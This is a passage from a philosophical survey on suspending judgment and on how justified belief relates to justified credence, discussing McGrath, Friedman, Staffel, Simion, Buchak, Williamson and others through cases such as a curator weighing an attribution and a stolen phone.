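McGrath answers Friedman by arguing that *agnosticism*, a neutral attitude, can do things that a mere lack of belief can't. To be agnostic is to have a degree of confidence that is too low for belief and too high for disbelief. Suppose the curator is agnostic about the attribution, and knows that the picture can be the one the painter describes in a certain letter only if he made it. She then can't rationally believe that it is the one in the letter. Merely having no view about the attribution would not make that belief irrational. Agnosticism also comes in degrees, so it can reflect how far the evidence favours each answer.

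This pressure has limits. The curator can be agnostic about whether the painter made the picture and still be sure that it came from his studio, even though the first claim entails that someone in the studio made it. Murphy argues more generally that we should reject some of the principles on which justified suspension about one claim would justify suspension about another.

Lord (2019) concludes in *Suspension of Judgment, Rationality's Competition, and the Reach of the Epistemic* that there are two kinds of suspension. One keeps a question open, which is the purpose Friedman has in mind, and the other closes it without an answer. Suppose someone asks you whether there was an even number of food particles in Karl Marx's beard when he died. You could drop the question, but you could also close it by adopting an attitude that disposes you to ignore it and anything that bears on it.

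McGrath's answer to Friedman's question seems the best. Given her evidence, the curator should have a middling degree of confidence whether or not she wants to investigate further, since she needs a degree of confidence to work out what else to believe. Friedman's and Lord's answers are about what the curator should do next with her own question, which depends on her interests as well as her evidence.

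### Waiting for better evidence

If someone asked the curator why she hasn't made up her mind, she would probably mention the tests. McGrath discusses a case of Mark Schroeder's in which you have had suspicious spots on your skin several times, and they have always turned out to be harmless. Now you have new ones, and your doctor has ordered a test that will settle the matter in a few days. Your evidence that the new spots are harmless is already fairly strong, but the coming test seems to be a good reason to suspend judgment until then. In a similar case, based on one of Joseph Raz's, it is midnight and you are too tired to compare two insurance plans properly, but you don't have to choose until tomorrow evening. It seems reasonable to suspend judgment until the morning.

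These cases conflict with the traditional view that only the strength of your present position affects what you are justified in thinking. A test that nobody has done yet isn't evidence about your skin, and the prospect of a test doesn't change what the curator's evidence supports today. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the results will raise the probability of the attribution to 90%, and a 25% chance that they will lower it to 10%. On average, she should expect the probability to be

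0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

which is what it is already. So if the coming tests justify her in suspending judgment, something other than her evidence is justifying her.

McGrath's solution is that the tests don't justify any attitude to the attribution. For McGrath, to suspend judgment is to put off judging because one aims to judge later or only when certain conditions hold, much as a child puts off eating her cake to save it for later. Better evidence next week can be a good reason to put off judging, but it can't be a reason for agnosticism, because nobody can reasonably have a middling degree of confidence *for the reason* that a test is due next week.

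Someone can put off judgment without being agnostic, and vice versa. Suppose you are reading the only document that bears on whether a political leader ordered the torture of a prisoner, and an official is on his way to destroy it. If the document makes it 50% likely that the leader gave the order, you should be agnostic, but you have no reason to put off judging, since you will never be in a better position. A juror, by contrast, might follow the judge's instruction to suspend judgment by putting the defendant's guilt out of her mind until the end of the trial, so that she has no degree of confidence in it. The curator does both, but for different reasons. If the laboratory burned down with the samples, she would lose her reason to wait, but she should still be agnostic.

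This seems right, but it leaves open how good a reason the tests are for waiting. McGrath imagines someone who decides to wait because a belief she forms later is more likely to be true. But the curator could form a belief today and revise it next week. Suppose she treats an error as just as bad as a truth is good, so that believing the attribution today has an expected score of 0.4*R*. If she waits, she scores 0 for the week, and she can form the same well-informed belief afterwards either way. By this measure, the tests give her no reason to wait unless judging early would make her later judgment worse, as it might if she finds it hard to abandon an opinion. McGrath thinks it is worth exploring whether we could use expected epistemic value to decide when to suspend judgment. If we can, the case for waiting will depend on details like these.

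### Suspending before the thinking is done

Staffel accepts McGrath's distinction but argues that it doesn't cover people who haven't finished thinking about the evidence they have. Detective Fletcher is investigating a murder and expects decisive DNA results tomorrow. In one version, her evidence so far is inconclusive, so she is right to be agnostic and to put off judging. In another, her evidence already points to the gardener. She would see this if she thought for a couple more hours, but she has sensibly decided to rest and wait for the results. She still seems justified in being agnostic. McGrath can't explain why, because agnosticism is supposed to fit a person's total evidence, and hers supports high confidence that the gardener did it.

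Staffel rejects the suggestion that Fletcher's agnosticism is justified because she doesn't yet appreciate what her evidence supports, since the same reasoning would excuse too many people. Detective Tupper, for example, jumps to a conclusion from part of his evidence and doesn't appreciate that the rest undermines it. His failure to notice this surely doesn't justify his belief.

Staffel therefore distinguishes between *terminal* attitudes, which are the conclusions of a person's reasoning, and *transitional* attitudes, which the person forms while still reasoning. Terminal attitudes have to fit the person's total evidence, as traditional theories require. A transitional attitude is justified for the time being if the person is using a permissible way of settling the question, and if the attitude is suitably attuned to the evidence considered so far and to how the person has considered it.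 Fletcher's agnosticism meets this standard, but Tupper's belief is a conclusion, so it has to meet the stricter one. This explanation doesn't depend on the DNA results, because Fletcher would still be justified in being agnostic while she was working things out even if she expected no more evidence.

The distinction also helps with a problem for Rosa's principle. Suppose a mathematician is considering a conjecture that she can't prove but that happens to be true. Mathematical truths follow from any evidence, so the conjecture has a probability of 1 on her evidence, which means her evidence isn't neutral. Rosa defends the principle by holding that suspending judgment isn't the rational response to the mathematician's evidence, although it may still be useful. Yet the mathematician doesn't seem to be making a mistake. On Staffel's view, she can be justified in suspending judgment as long as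 she is still working on the problem. If the proof is beyond her abilities, some evidentialists would add that her evidence doesn't support the conjecture *for her*, so she could also be justified in suspending judgment as a conclusion.

Ernest Sosa presents a case like Fletcher's as a challenge to evidentialism. McCain replies that someone who is still deliberating should put off judging and take no attitude toward the question at all. Evidentialism, as McCain understands it, requires only that *if* she takes an attitude, it fits her evidence. Similarly, American drivers have to keep to the right, but people who stay at home don't break that rule.

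But Fletcher probably has some degree of confidence about the gardener. If her sergeant asked whether to have the gardener's house watched overnight, she would have to rely on that confidence to answer, and some degrees of confidence would be more reasonable than others. McCain has to say that any attitude Fletcher could take tonight would be deficient in some way. Staffel can say that a middling degree of confidence is justified, but Staffel needs two standards of justification to say it.

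She considers whether one standard would be enough if thinking produced new evidence. Fletcher's evidence would then support agnosticism tonight, and would support belief once she noticed how the facts fit together. But this leads to a regress. To be justified in believing that the gardener did it, Fletcher has to see that her evidence supports this. If seeing it adds to her evidence, she then has to see that the larger body of evidence supports it too, and so on forever. The best way to stop the regress is to deny that such insights always count as evidence. But then her evidence may stay the same while she thinks, so it can't explain why her justified attitude changes.

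Sosa also asks how anyone could base a suspension of judgment on evidence. A belief can be based on evidence that favours what the person believes, but no evidence favours a suspension in that way. A person who suspends judgment may even have no relevant evidence. McCain answers that she can base her suspension on her *appreciation* of her evidence, which means that it appears to her that her total evidence supports neither answer. Appreciation needn't be sophisticated, since even a young child can have the impression of having no idea what the answer is. It also helps with Sosa's remaining challenge, that a person who reaches the right attitude is partly lucky unless she is guided by the fact that she has considered all her relevant evidence and that it is sufficient. McCain builds this into appreciation by requiring that it appear to her that her total evidence sufficiently supports her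 attitude.

McCain admits that a regress like the one Staffel describes threatens again if appreciation is part of the evidence that justifies the curator. Evidentialists can instead treat appreciation as part of what it takes to base an attitude on evidence, which seems safer. On this view, the curator's suspension is well founded if she suspends because her evidence seems insufficient to her, but not if she suspends because she dislikes the dealer.

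### What counts as a reason to suspend

According to Schroeder, the curator's reasons for believing are sufficient only if they weigh at least as much as her reasons for withholding belief. To apply this, we need to know what reasons for withholding are. Simion's principles suggest that a person has a reason to suspend belief just in case she lacks sufficient reason to believe. But combining the two ideas is circular. We would have to weigh the reasons for withholding to tell whether the reasons for believing are sufficient, but we couldn't tell whether there were any reasons for withholding until we knew that. If the two kinds of reason compete, having a reason to suspend can't just be lacking sufficient reason to believe.

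Some philosophers hold that reasons are premises of good reasoning. On this account, the inventory entry is a reason to believe the attribution because inferring the attribution from the entry would be good reasoning. Critics object that the account can't handle reasons to suspend judgment. McHugh, in *Reasons to Suspend Judgment as Premises of Good Reasoning*, argues that it can, given some plausible assumptions about suspension and reasoning. The idea has some appeal, since "his pupils copied him well and I can't tell their work apart, so I'll leave it open" sounds like good reasoning.

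Some reasons to suspend judgment may not be evidence. Suppose a person discovers that several of her beliefs can't all be true. She doesn't learn which of them is false, but she seems to have a reason to suspend judgment about them. Schmidt argues that such a reason is epistemic but not evidential. In a commentary on Schmidt, McHugh considers two replies. An evidentialist could say that evidence alone accounts for such cases, though McHugh suspects that it doesn't fully do so. Or she could say that the conflict is a reason for something other than an attitude to the propositions. The second reply resembles McGrath's treatment of the coming tests, and it seems right about Anita, who knows that one of her hundred quiz answers is wrong. She has a good reason to recheck her answers, but it doesn't follow that she has a reason to give up any of them.

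Lord holds that reasons to suspend, some of them practical, compete directly with reasons to believe. Belief disposes a person to rely on a proposition, while the kind of suspension that keeps a question open disposes her to investigate without relying on either answer. Sarah and Yvette have a cheque to deposit on a Friday, but there is a long queue at the bank. Sarah was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she has good reason to think the bank will be open tomorrow. If there is no hurry, she may believe that it will. But if they can't pay their mortgage unless they deposit the cheque by Sunday, Lord thinks she has a strong reason to keep the question open, which defeats her reasons for believing. This offers a new explanation of the two travellers at Back Bay Station, which is that the second has a stronger reason to suspend, though her evidence is no weaker than the first's.

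The explanation depends on Sarah having a reason not to *believe* that the bank will be open, and not just a reason to check. Lord agrees that a surgeon can rationally believe that she needs to remove a patient's liver and still look for more information. The surgeon doesn't count as suspending judgment, because she is still disposed to rely on her belief. But then Sarah could also rationally believe that the bank will be open and still check its hours.

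Lord also thinks that practical reasons can justify burying a question. Jason is a struggling doctoral student who has worked for years to get this far and has no good alternative. Evidence is mounting that he will fail. Lord suggests that Jason may have good reason to bury the question of whether he will succeed, so that he can persevere. Shep has the same evidence but little passion for the subject and a trust fund to live on, so perhaps he should believe that he will fail and do something else.

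This is hard to reconcile with another of Lord's examples, a tobacco company scientist who would be safer in court if he had no opinion about whether smoking kills. Lord says the scientist's legal trouble doesn't compete with the evidence. But if Jason's interests can give him a reason to ignore evidence, the scientist's interests should give him one too. Lord could reply that the scientist's evidence is overwhelming and Jason's isn't. But then the scientist's interests do compete with his evidence, which outweighs them.

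A bribe raises the same difficulty for McGrath. We can normally tell that money is the wrong kind of reason for a belief because people can't readily believe things for money, and being paid doesn't make a belief rational. But you can put off judging for $1,000, and doing so isn't irrational. McGrath tentatively suggests that the epistemic rules for suspending might derive from those for attitudes. Roughly, you epistemically ought to suspend judgment if you would be doing so in all the relevant situations in which your beliefs and degrees of confidence were as they ought to be. This would exclude the bribe as a reason, but it might also exclude the coming tests, since the curator's degree of confidence could be as it ought to be whether or not she waited for them.

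According to *Suspension of judgement* (2023), more than one attitude can be permissible in the same situation if there are independent reasons to suspend, which are neither reasons to believe nor reasons to disbelieve. For example, the curator's reasons for believing the attribution could be as good as her reasons for leaving it open, and then either response would be fitting.

### Suspension and reliable methods

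The discussion so far has mostly assumed that justification depends on evidence. Reliabilists such as Goldman think it depends instead on how reliably a process produces true beliefs. Feldman and Conee think this theory explains justified suspension poorly, because suspensions are neither true nor false and so don't affect how reliable a process is. Tang uses two characters in *Reliabilism and the Suspension of Belief* to show how serious the problem is. Sceptical Sue suspends judgment about everything that her evidence doesn't strictly entail or rule out. Her few beliefs are nearly all true, so her method is reliable, but many of her suspensions are unjustified because she has excellent evidence. Credulous Callum suspends judgment when his evidence is balanced, which seems justified, but believes anything that it favours even slightly. This makes his method unreliable, although Feldman and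 Conee's low standard for belief would permit it.

One repair is to score suspensions as well as beliefs. A true belief gets a penalty of 0, a false belief gets 1, and a suspension gets 0.25, which is the squared distance between one half and the truth. An attitude is then justified if it comes from a process with a low average penalty. Suppose Sue considers 100 propositions, correctly believes ten and suspends judgment about the other 90. Her average penalty is 0.225. Someone who forms a belief about all 100 and is wrong about 20 has an average penalty of 0.2. His lower penalty means the standard could count all his beliefs as justified and none of hers, even though all of hers are true. Tang rejects the repair because it ties the justification of beliefs too closely to the justification of suspensions.

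On Tang's preferred proposal, a person's suspension of judgment is justified if the propositions she suspends judgment about on the same kind of basis are true neither very often nor very rarely, and if no wider body of her evidence would give a different frequency. The curator's suspension is justified if the painter made 70% of the pictures in cases like hers, as long as 70% doesn't count as very high. The condition about wider evidence rules out suspending judgment by ignoring what one knows. For example, someone who has just seen a coin land heads can't justify suspending judgment about how it landed by pointing out that the coin is fair.

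This clause looks slightly too strict. If the curator overlooked a document that would lower the frequency from 70% to 65%, her suspension would be unjustified under it, even though she should suspend judgment at 65% too. An easy fix would be to count only evidence that would move the frequency out of the middle range.

Tang also considers a proposal closer to ordinary reliabilism. On this proposal, a suspension is justified if the person has no reliable way of reaching a justified belief on either side and her way of suspending mostly leads her to suspend in cases like that. Tang thinks both proposals could work but prefers the one about evidence because it extends more easily to credences. So reliabilists can explain justified suspension, but the better explanation draws heavily on evidentialism. That explanation also gives the same result as the threshold view about lotteries, since tickets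 lose so often that the odds could not justify suspending judgment.

### When suspending is a mistake

Sue suspends too much because she is too cautious, but people can also suspend judgment to avoid a conclusion they don't like. Simion (2024), in *Permissible Suspension and Evidence Resistance*, discusses people who refuse to accept well-supported claims about vaccines or the climate. These cases are a problem for the view that belief is permissible only if it is knowledge. That view seems to imply that one should suspend judgment about anything one doesn't know. But knowing something requires believing it, so someone who, for political reasons, rejects what all the experts tell him doesn't know it. On this view, he ought to suspend judgment, and his own refusal to believe would be the reason why.

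Sosa's theory compares judging to archery. A good hunter shoots only if her shot would succeed through skill, and holding back when the wind is too strong is part of hunting well. In the same way, a person suspends judgment properly when she does so because she lacks the competence to answer the question. This fits the curator, who can't reliably tell the painter's brushwork from his pupils'. Sosa treats the decision not to take up a question at all as a matter of how to live, not of knowledge. Similarly, a tennis player who stops because he feels a heart attack coming on hasn't made a good or bad tennis decision.

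Simion objects to Sosa's theory with the case of Gabriel, a scientist who believes nothing his female colleagues say. Gabriel has done two experiments that point in opposite directions, so he suspends judgment about his hypothesis. His colleague Dana then tells him about a serious flaw in one of them, and he ignores her. His suspension is no longer justified, but Sosa's theory seems to permit it, since Gabriel's sexism leaves him without the competence to learn from what Dana says. Sosa could reply that Gabriel takes up the question of the flaw just by hearing her, and then handles it badly. Simion therefore changes the case so that Gabriel stops listening whenever a woman speaks and never registers the remark. His suspension is no better justified in this version. Bernecker and Rosa (2025), in *On the accuracy and aptness of suspension*, also argue that Sosa makes proper suspension too easy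 in some ways and too hard in others.

On Simion's own view, a suspension is justified when it comes from a properly functioning capacity for producing knowledge. Such a capacity takes in the facts it easily can, then produces a belief if they are sufficient and a suspension if they aren't. Gabriel could easily have taken in what Dana said, so his suspension isn't justified. Feldman and Conee considered the physicist justified even though he was too wrapped up in his own success to hear an objection, because they count only the evidence a person has.

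The curator could be in the same position. Suppose the laboratory's report arrives and identifies the painter's fingerprint, but she leaves it unopened because she has publicly favoured a pupil as the artist. The evidence she has still supports the attribution only to 70%. On Feldman and Conee's approach, her attitude to the attribution is no less justified than it was last week, although she is avoiding the truth. On Simion's approach, she is no longer justified in suspending judgment, at least if reading the report counts as easy.

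One objection to Simion's view is that it asks people to believe far too much, since there are always countless facts they could easily take in. Friedman gives the example of someone who spends an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building and misses nearly everything going on around her. Simion replies that attention is limited. While the woman is counting, she isn't in a position to know that a man in a green hat has just left the station, so she has no obligation to form a belief about him. This is a sensible limit, but Gabriel could try to use it too, since he can't take in what Dana says while he isn't listening. Simion can answer that a remark addressed directly to him was among the easiest facts for him to take in. But the man in the green hat was in plain view, so Simion still has to explain why counting windows prevents someone from being in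 a position to know a fact and refusing to listen doesn't.

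## Why degrees of confidence have their own standard of justification

Whether or not the curator puts off judging, she needs some degree of confidence in the attribution. If the director asks this afternoon how much to insure the picture for, she can't wait for the laboratory. Nearly everyone would say that she should be 70% confident, because that is how strongly her evidence supports the attribution. This answer applies what we can call the matching norm: a person's credence in a proposition should equal the degree to which her total evidence supports it. If *E* is her evidence,

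cr(*p*) = Pr(*p* | *E*).

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, report that philosophers widely accept something like this, though Jason Stanley dissents.

By this norm, the curator's credence of 0.7 is fully justified, even if she is at most partly justified in believing the attribution. Suppose an archivist finds a bill of sale that raises the support for the attribution to 95%. The curator is then better justified in believing it, but a credence of 0.7 is no longer justified because it is too low. Belief requires a minimum level of support, whereas a credence must match the level of support and can be either too high or too low.

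A simple way of scoring credences illustrates this. Give a credence of *x* a penalty equal to its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. At 70% support, the expected penalty is

0.7(1 − *x*)² + 0.3*x*² = 0.21 + (*x* − 0.7)²,

which is smallest when *x* is 0.7. Credences of 0.5 and 0.9 both have an expected penalty of 0.25, and certainty has one of 0.3. In the accuracy argument for the threshold view, the best attitude at 70% depended on how bad the curator thought errors were. Here she has no such choice to make. But philosophers usually pick scoring rules that have this feature, so the calculation illustrates the matching norm more than it proves it.

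*Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) argues against David Hume's claim that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence, on the grounds that it conflicts with compelling norms about how rational belief changes over time. Memory could give rise to such a conflict. Someone who read a convincing letter years ago and has forgotten it may have lost her evidence, but it seems odd that she should lose confidence just because she can't remember why she had it. The curator doesn't face this problem, because she has her file open in front of her.

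### Two kinds of coherence

In his 1992 paper on the threshold view, Richard Foley distinguished the epistemology of belief, which concerns what a person should believe, from the epistemology of degrees of belief, which concerns how confident she should be. The two also have different rules about which attitudes a person can rationally hold together.

Credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose the curator has a credence of 0.7 that the painter made the picture and a credence of 0.6 that he didn't. She would think £70 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if he made it, and £60 a fair price for one that pays £100 if he didn't. If she bought both, she would spend £130 and get back £100, whoever made the picture. Something is wrong with her credences, but her beliefs need not be inconsistent, since she may believe neither answer.

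The opposite can happen with the catalogue of 300 claims. On the threshold view, the curator's beliefs about it could be inconsistent, but her credences, 0.99 in each claim and about 0.05 in all of them together, are what the laws of probability require. Foley, who accepted such inconsistent beliefs as rational, thought we would still need a theory of belief, because people often want plain statements from one another rather than a list of probabilities.

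But beliefs and credences can have separate rules of coherence and still share a standard of justification. For a threshold theorist like Foley, evidence determines how confident a person should be, and a belief is justified if that confidence is high enough. On this view, anyone who knew the threshold and all of the curator's justified credences could work out all of her justified beliefs.

### The stolen phone

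Buchak, in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, argues that a high credence can be justified without being enough to justify belief. Suppose you leave a seminar room to get a drink and come back to find your phone gone. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room. You don't know either of them well, but suppose you do know that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake took it should therefore be 10/11, or about 91%. If you had to bet, with only money at stake, you should bet on Jake. But Buchak thinks this isn't enough for you to believe that he took it. If you accused him, he could fairly protest that your evidence is only about men in general.

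Now suppose that men and women steal phones equally often, but a witness who is right 90% of the time says she saw Jake take yours. Your credence should be 90%, slightly lower than before, yet it now seems reasonable to believe that he did it. No threshold can give both results, because 91% reaches any threshold that 90% reaches. Letting the threshold vary with the stakes doesn't help, because both cases involve the same phone and the same suspect, so the stakes are the same.

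One plausible explanation is that the witness's report depends on what Jake did. If he hadn't taken the phone, she probably wouldn't have said that he had, but he would still have been a man. According to Buchak, a person's credences need not reflect this difference, because probabilities alone don't generally distinguish a cause from a mere correlation.

A credence based on statistics can be slightly more resistant to new evidence than one based on a witness, so resistance to new evidence does not seem to explain the difference. Buchak tests this explanation on a pair of cases about buses, and the same calculation works for the phone. Suppose that another witness, also 90% reliable, says that Barbara took it. Your credence in Jake's guilt should then fall from 91% to about 53% if you started from the statistics, and from 90% to 50% if you started from the first witness.

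Buchak also thinks that a person can rationally lose a belief while becoming more confident that it is true. Kelly, a game show contestant, believes that she won't win and is 95% confident of it, because she thinks that another contestant will choose the winner and that he hates her. Then she learns that a fair lottery with 100 tickets will decide. Her credence should rise to 99%, but she should now believe only that she almost certainly won't win. So in Buchak's view, evidence determines justified credence and justified belief separately. They usually go together because most evidence that justifies high confidence also justifies belief.

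The difference matters for blame. Buchak proposes that you should blame someone if and only if you believe, or know, that she did something wrong, and in proportion to how bad it was. If you believe that someone shoplifted a chocolate bar, and are 99% confident of it, you blame her a little. If you are 20% confident that someone stole from a hungry orphan, you don't blame him at all, rather than blaming him a fifth as much as you would a known thief.

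Statistics about groups can still be a good basis for other decisions. A doctor may choose a drug because people from the patient's social background are more likely to have a condition that it suits. But a policeman shouldn't stop more drivers from that background on the grounds that they are more likely to be unfit to drive. Buchak thinks the difference is that stopping someone implies a judgment about her character, while prescribing a drug does not.

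The phrase "or know" gives threshold theorists a possible reply. If blame requires knowledge, they can agree that you shouldn't blame Jake but still hold that you may believe he took the phone, just as Feldman and Conee let the curator believe an attribution that she doesn't know to be true. Buchak then needs the further intuition that you shouldn't even believe it. That intuition seems right for outright belief, but it is hard to separate from the unfairness of accusing him. The owner of the computer who hasn't looked at its screen is a better example because nobody is accused.

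### Keeping the threshold

Threshold theorists could reply that these intuitions are mistaken. Fassio and Gao, in *Belief, Credence and Statistical Evidence*, know of only one philosopher, David Papineau, who explicitly says so. They prefer to revise the threshold view so that a credence that reaches the threshold justifies belief only if the person also has some non-statistical evidence for the proposition, roughly the sort that gives it normic support. The statistics about men then don't justify any belief about Jake, however confident they should make you. The witness's report does, if 90% reaches the threshold.

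This gives the right results about the phone, but it concedes a good deal to Buchak, because your credences and a threshold would no longer be enough to work out what to believe. You would also need to know what kind of evidence you had. Fassio and Gao try to bring belief and credence closer together by arguing that the kind of evidence matters to credence too. They change the computer example so that the chance of a blue screen is 999 in 1,000. Bruce, who misreports the colour 1% of the time in such situations, looks at the screen and tells the owner that it is green. By the standard calculation, the owner should still be about 91% confident that the screen is blue. Fassio and Gao find this absurd and conclude that non-statistical evidence should count for more than statistical evidence when a person has both.

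But the standard answer seems right. If the owner switched on the computer 100,000 times, the screen would be blue about 99,900 times and green about 100 times. Bruce would say "green" on 999 of the blue occasions and 99 of the green ones. So the screen would be blue on 999 of the 1,098 occasions when he said "green", or 91%. An owner who believed him each time he said "green" would be wrong about ten times as often as she was right. The answer may sound absurd only because real people with normal eyesight hardly ever mistake a blue screen for a green one.

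Fassio and Gao respond to these worries by distinguishing credences from estimates of probability. They think that estimates guide our bets, while credence aims first at reaching a level sufficient for rational belief and only second at reducing the risk of error. But then it isn't clear why the owner should care about her credence when it differs from her estimate. It seems better to put the extra condition only on belief. A threshold theorist who does this accepts one standard for credence, which depends only on how probable the evidence makes a proposition, and another for belief, which also depends on the kind of evidence.

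### What belief adds to confidence

If credence and belief have different standards, we might expect them to do different jobs. Ross and Schroeder illustrate one job for belief with Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD to a shop on Canal Street. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it will skip Canal Street and he will also have to pay a $5 fine. The Broadway train would cost him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express.

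Renzo has ignored nearly everything that could go wrong. The fare may have changed, the Broadway train may be running late, or someone may rob him on the way. He can't be certain that none of this will happen, but he treats it as true that it won't. If he took account of just ten such possibilities, each of which might or might not happen, he would have to compare his options in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, different situations, and he doesn't have time for that. He can't always stop to work out which risks to ignore either, because he would have to ignore some risks while doing so. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people need automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain propositions as true in their reasoning, and that belief plays this role. On their account, people should still be able to override these dispositions when a mistake would be serious.

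The curator relies on beliefs like this to arrive at 70%. She takes it for granted that nobody has put another picture's inventory in the file, and that she is not confusing the painter with someone of the same name. If she also took the attribution for granted, she would be ignoring a 30% chance of error, which is far too high. So she can have the right credence in the attribution without being entitled to take it for granted.

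A person with unlimited time and memory could consider every possibility and might not need beliefs for this purpose. Buchak's argument would still apply to her, because she would need beliefs to blame people.

Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, gives a different reason to distinguish belief from credence. A juror hears strong evidence against the accused and updates her credence that he is guilty, but she forms no outright belief until both sides have finished, so that she can give all the evidence a fair hearing. Suppose her credence is 0.6 after the first witness, 0.95 after the fingerprint expert and 0.4 after the alibi. Each could be exactly the right credence at the time. If she had come to believe he was guilty after the expert testified, she might have listened to the alibi only to look for flaws.

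Williamson's juror keeps her credence up to date, which is probably easier during a long trial than putting the question of guilt out of her mind, as McGrath's juror did. If she ignored the fingerprints until the closing arguments, her credence wouldn't match her evidence in the meantime. But she doesn't seem to break any rule by having no belief about guilt until then. A threshold theorist who thinks that people *must* believe whatever they are confident enough of has to say that she does break a rule.

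### Credence without belief

We wouldn't need two standards if we could do without one of the attitudes. Buchak lists Richard Jeffrey and David Christensen among the philosophers who have tried to do without belief. Christensen allows that the notion of belief is useful but suspects it captures nothing important about rationality.

This works fairly well for choices like Renzo's. According to standard decision theory, a person should choose the option with the highest expected value, given her credences and how much she values each outcome. The theory doesn't mention belief, though it could allow limited reasoners like Renzo to use beliefs as a shortcut.

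Blame is more difficult, because it doesn't seem to scale with confidence. Buchak suggests a way to test the proposal that the right amount of blame is the severity of the offence multiplied by your credence that the person committed it. Suppose that one colleague misses a meeting and may have had a good excuse, while another turns up late and you know that he had none. If the proposal were right, at some level of doubt you should take exactly the same attitude to both. It seems more accurate to say that you blame the absent colleague for something worse but doubt whether you should. Similarly, we expect a jury to decide whether a defendant committed the crime, rather than have the court give her two years in prison if the jury is 90% confident of her guilt and four years if it is 95% confident.

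A better proposal treats blaming as an action, which you should perform when its expected moral value is higher than that of not blaming. To get the right result about Jake, we can add that it is bad in itself to blame someone on statistics alone. Buchak replies that a large enough benefit would outweigh this badness, so you would have to blame him if the statistics were strong enough. She thinks this is never justified, even if 99.9% of people like him steal, though she admits that allowing it in extreme cases might not change our ordinary views very much. The proposal also doesn't explain why blaming someone on statistics alone is bad. Buchak's explanation is that blaming Jake means taking a stand on whether he did it, which statistics about men don't entitle you to do.

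Someone could also identify belief with a credence of 1 and say that you should blame people only when you are certain of their guilt, but that would excuse nearly everyone. An example from Williamson also counts against identifying belief with a credence of 1. Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The chance that it will land tails at least once is 1, and so is her credence, but she cautiously avoids believing it. An endless run of heads has a probability of 0, but so does every other particular sequence, so if she excluded sequences for that reason, she would have to exclude them all, even though one of them will occur.

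### Belief without credence

Williamson also doubts that people really have credences of the kind philosophers describe. Someone may think that number 7 has the best chance of winning a race and still say that she has "no confidence" that he will win, without meaning that he has no chance. Credences are also hard to reason with. Suppose the curator believes that either the inventory is wrong or the painter made the picture, and that the inventory isn't wrong. She can conclude that the painter made it. But if she is only 80% confident of each premise, her credence that the painter made the picture could be anything from 60% to 80%.

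These are good reasons to doubt that people have thousands of precise credences. But anyone who wants to do without credence has to explain why the curator would insure the picture for more than a pupil's copy and less than an undoubted original. The obvious explanation is that she *believes* the attribution is about 70% likely.

If credences just are beliefs about evidential probability, they don't need a standard of their own. We can judge the curator's credence of 0.7 as we judge any other belief, by asking how well her evidence supports the proposition that the attribution is 70% likely. The matching norm then requires this belief to be true. Lennertz also notes that views that treat credences as thoughts about probability may explain why credences should obey the laws of probability, since thoughts that break those laws can't all be true. Such views also make sense of complicated thoughts,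 such as the thought that the attribution is 90% likely if the inventory is at least twice as likely to be genuine as to be a forgery.

Perhaps the most common objection is that no interpretation of probability gives such a thought the right content. The thought can't be about objective chance, because the chance that the attribution is correct is either 1 or 0. It can't be about frequency, which is how often something happens across many cases, because she is thinking about one picture. Her credence can't be a belief about her own degree of confidence either. A credence of 0.7 would then be a belief that she has a credence of 0.7, which is circular, and it would be about her mind rather than the picture. Lennertz accepts these points but thinks they don't rule out evidential probability.

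The dealer's letter is a problem even for this interpretation, because the curator may reasonably have a middling credence while knowing that her evidence makes the attribution either certain or impossible. Lennertz answers, in the journal *Ergo* (July 2025), that she *accepts* a middling probability without believing it, as people do with other useful falsehoods. For example, Zelda is using her complicated theory of tipping to work out the tip for a table of five. She gets $45, checks her sum and gets $55, and keeps alternating between the two. Her parking meter is about to run out, so she settles on $50 and asks everyone for $10. She believes that the correct tip is either $45 or $55, so she knows that $50 is wrong, but it is reasonable for her to use it.

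Lennertz leaves open whether accepting a probability in this way counts as having a credence, and both answers raise problems. If it does count, then some credences are reasonable because they help a person pursue an inquiry, not because they match her evidence. The matching norm would then need an exception, since the letter supports the attribution either completely or not at all. If it doesn't count, the curator has no credence in the attribution, even though she would bet on it and insure it just as someone with a middling credence would. Lennertz suggests that we mistake her acceptance for a credence because it guides her actions in the same way. Making an exception for people who can't tell what their evidence supports seems less of a problem than denying that the curator has a credence.

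Without the letter, the curator can believe that the attribution is 70% likely. If that belief is her credence, the same standard of justification applies to it as to a belief in the attribution. But the two beliefs are in different propositions, so she can be fully justified in her credence without being justified in believing the attribution.

### Is a credence of 0.7 a partial belief?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows common practice in contrasting full belief with partial belief, which comes in degrees. If a credence of 0.7 really is a partial belief, there is a neat account of what the curator may believe given the evidence, namely that partial justification licenses partial belief.

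In Clarke and Staffel's exchange *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), Clarke argues that credences are degrees of belief. Clarke holds that credence is a technical generalisation of the ordinary notion of belief, just as the ellipse is a generalisation of the circle. But even if that is right, it doesn't show that a middling credence is a *partial* belief, since a long, thin ellipse isn't part of a circle, or a circle to some extent.

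If every credence above 0 were a partial belief, the curator would partially believe both that the painter made the picture and that he didn't. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of 10,000 would partially believe that she would win. Both claims sound odd. Someone who is 70% likely to get a visa doesn't have a partial visa, and similarly, someone who is 70% confident of something may not partly believe it.

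Belief and credence also differ in what counts as being mistaken. Buchak points out that someone who believes a proposition rules out that it is false, whereas someone with a high credence leaves that possibility open. If the laboratory finds a modern pigment, a curator who believed the attribution will have to admit she was wrong, but one who was only 70% confident won't. Williamson makes the same point with a more extreme case. Lottie has one of 10,000 lottery tickets and a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose, but she cautiously avoids believing that it will. When the ticket wins, she hasn't been mistaken about anything. If someone can have a credence of 0.9999 without any belief that the ticket will lose, it is hard to see why a credence of 0.7 should be seven tenths of a belief.

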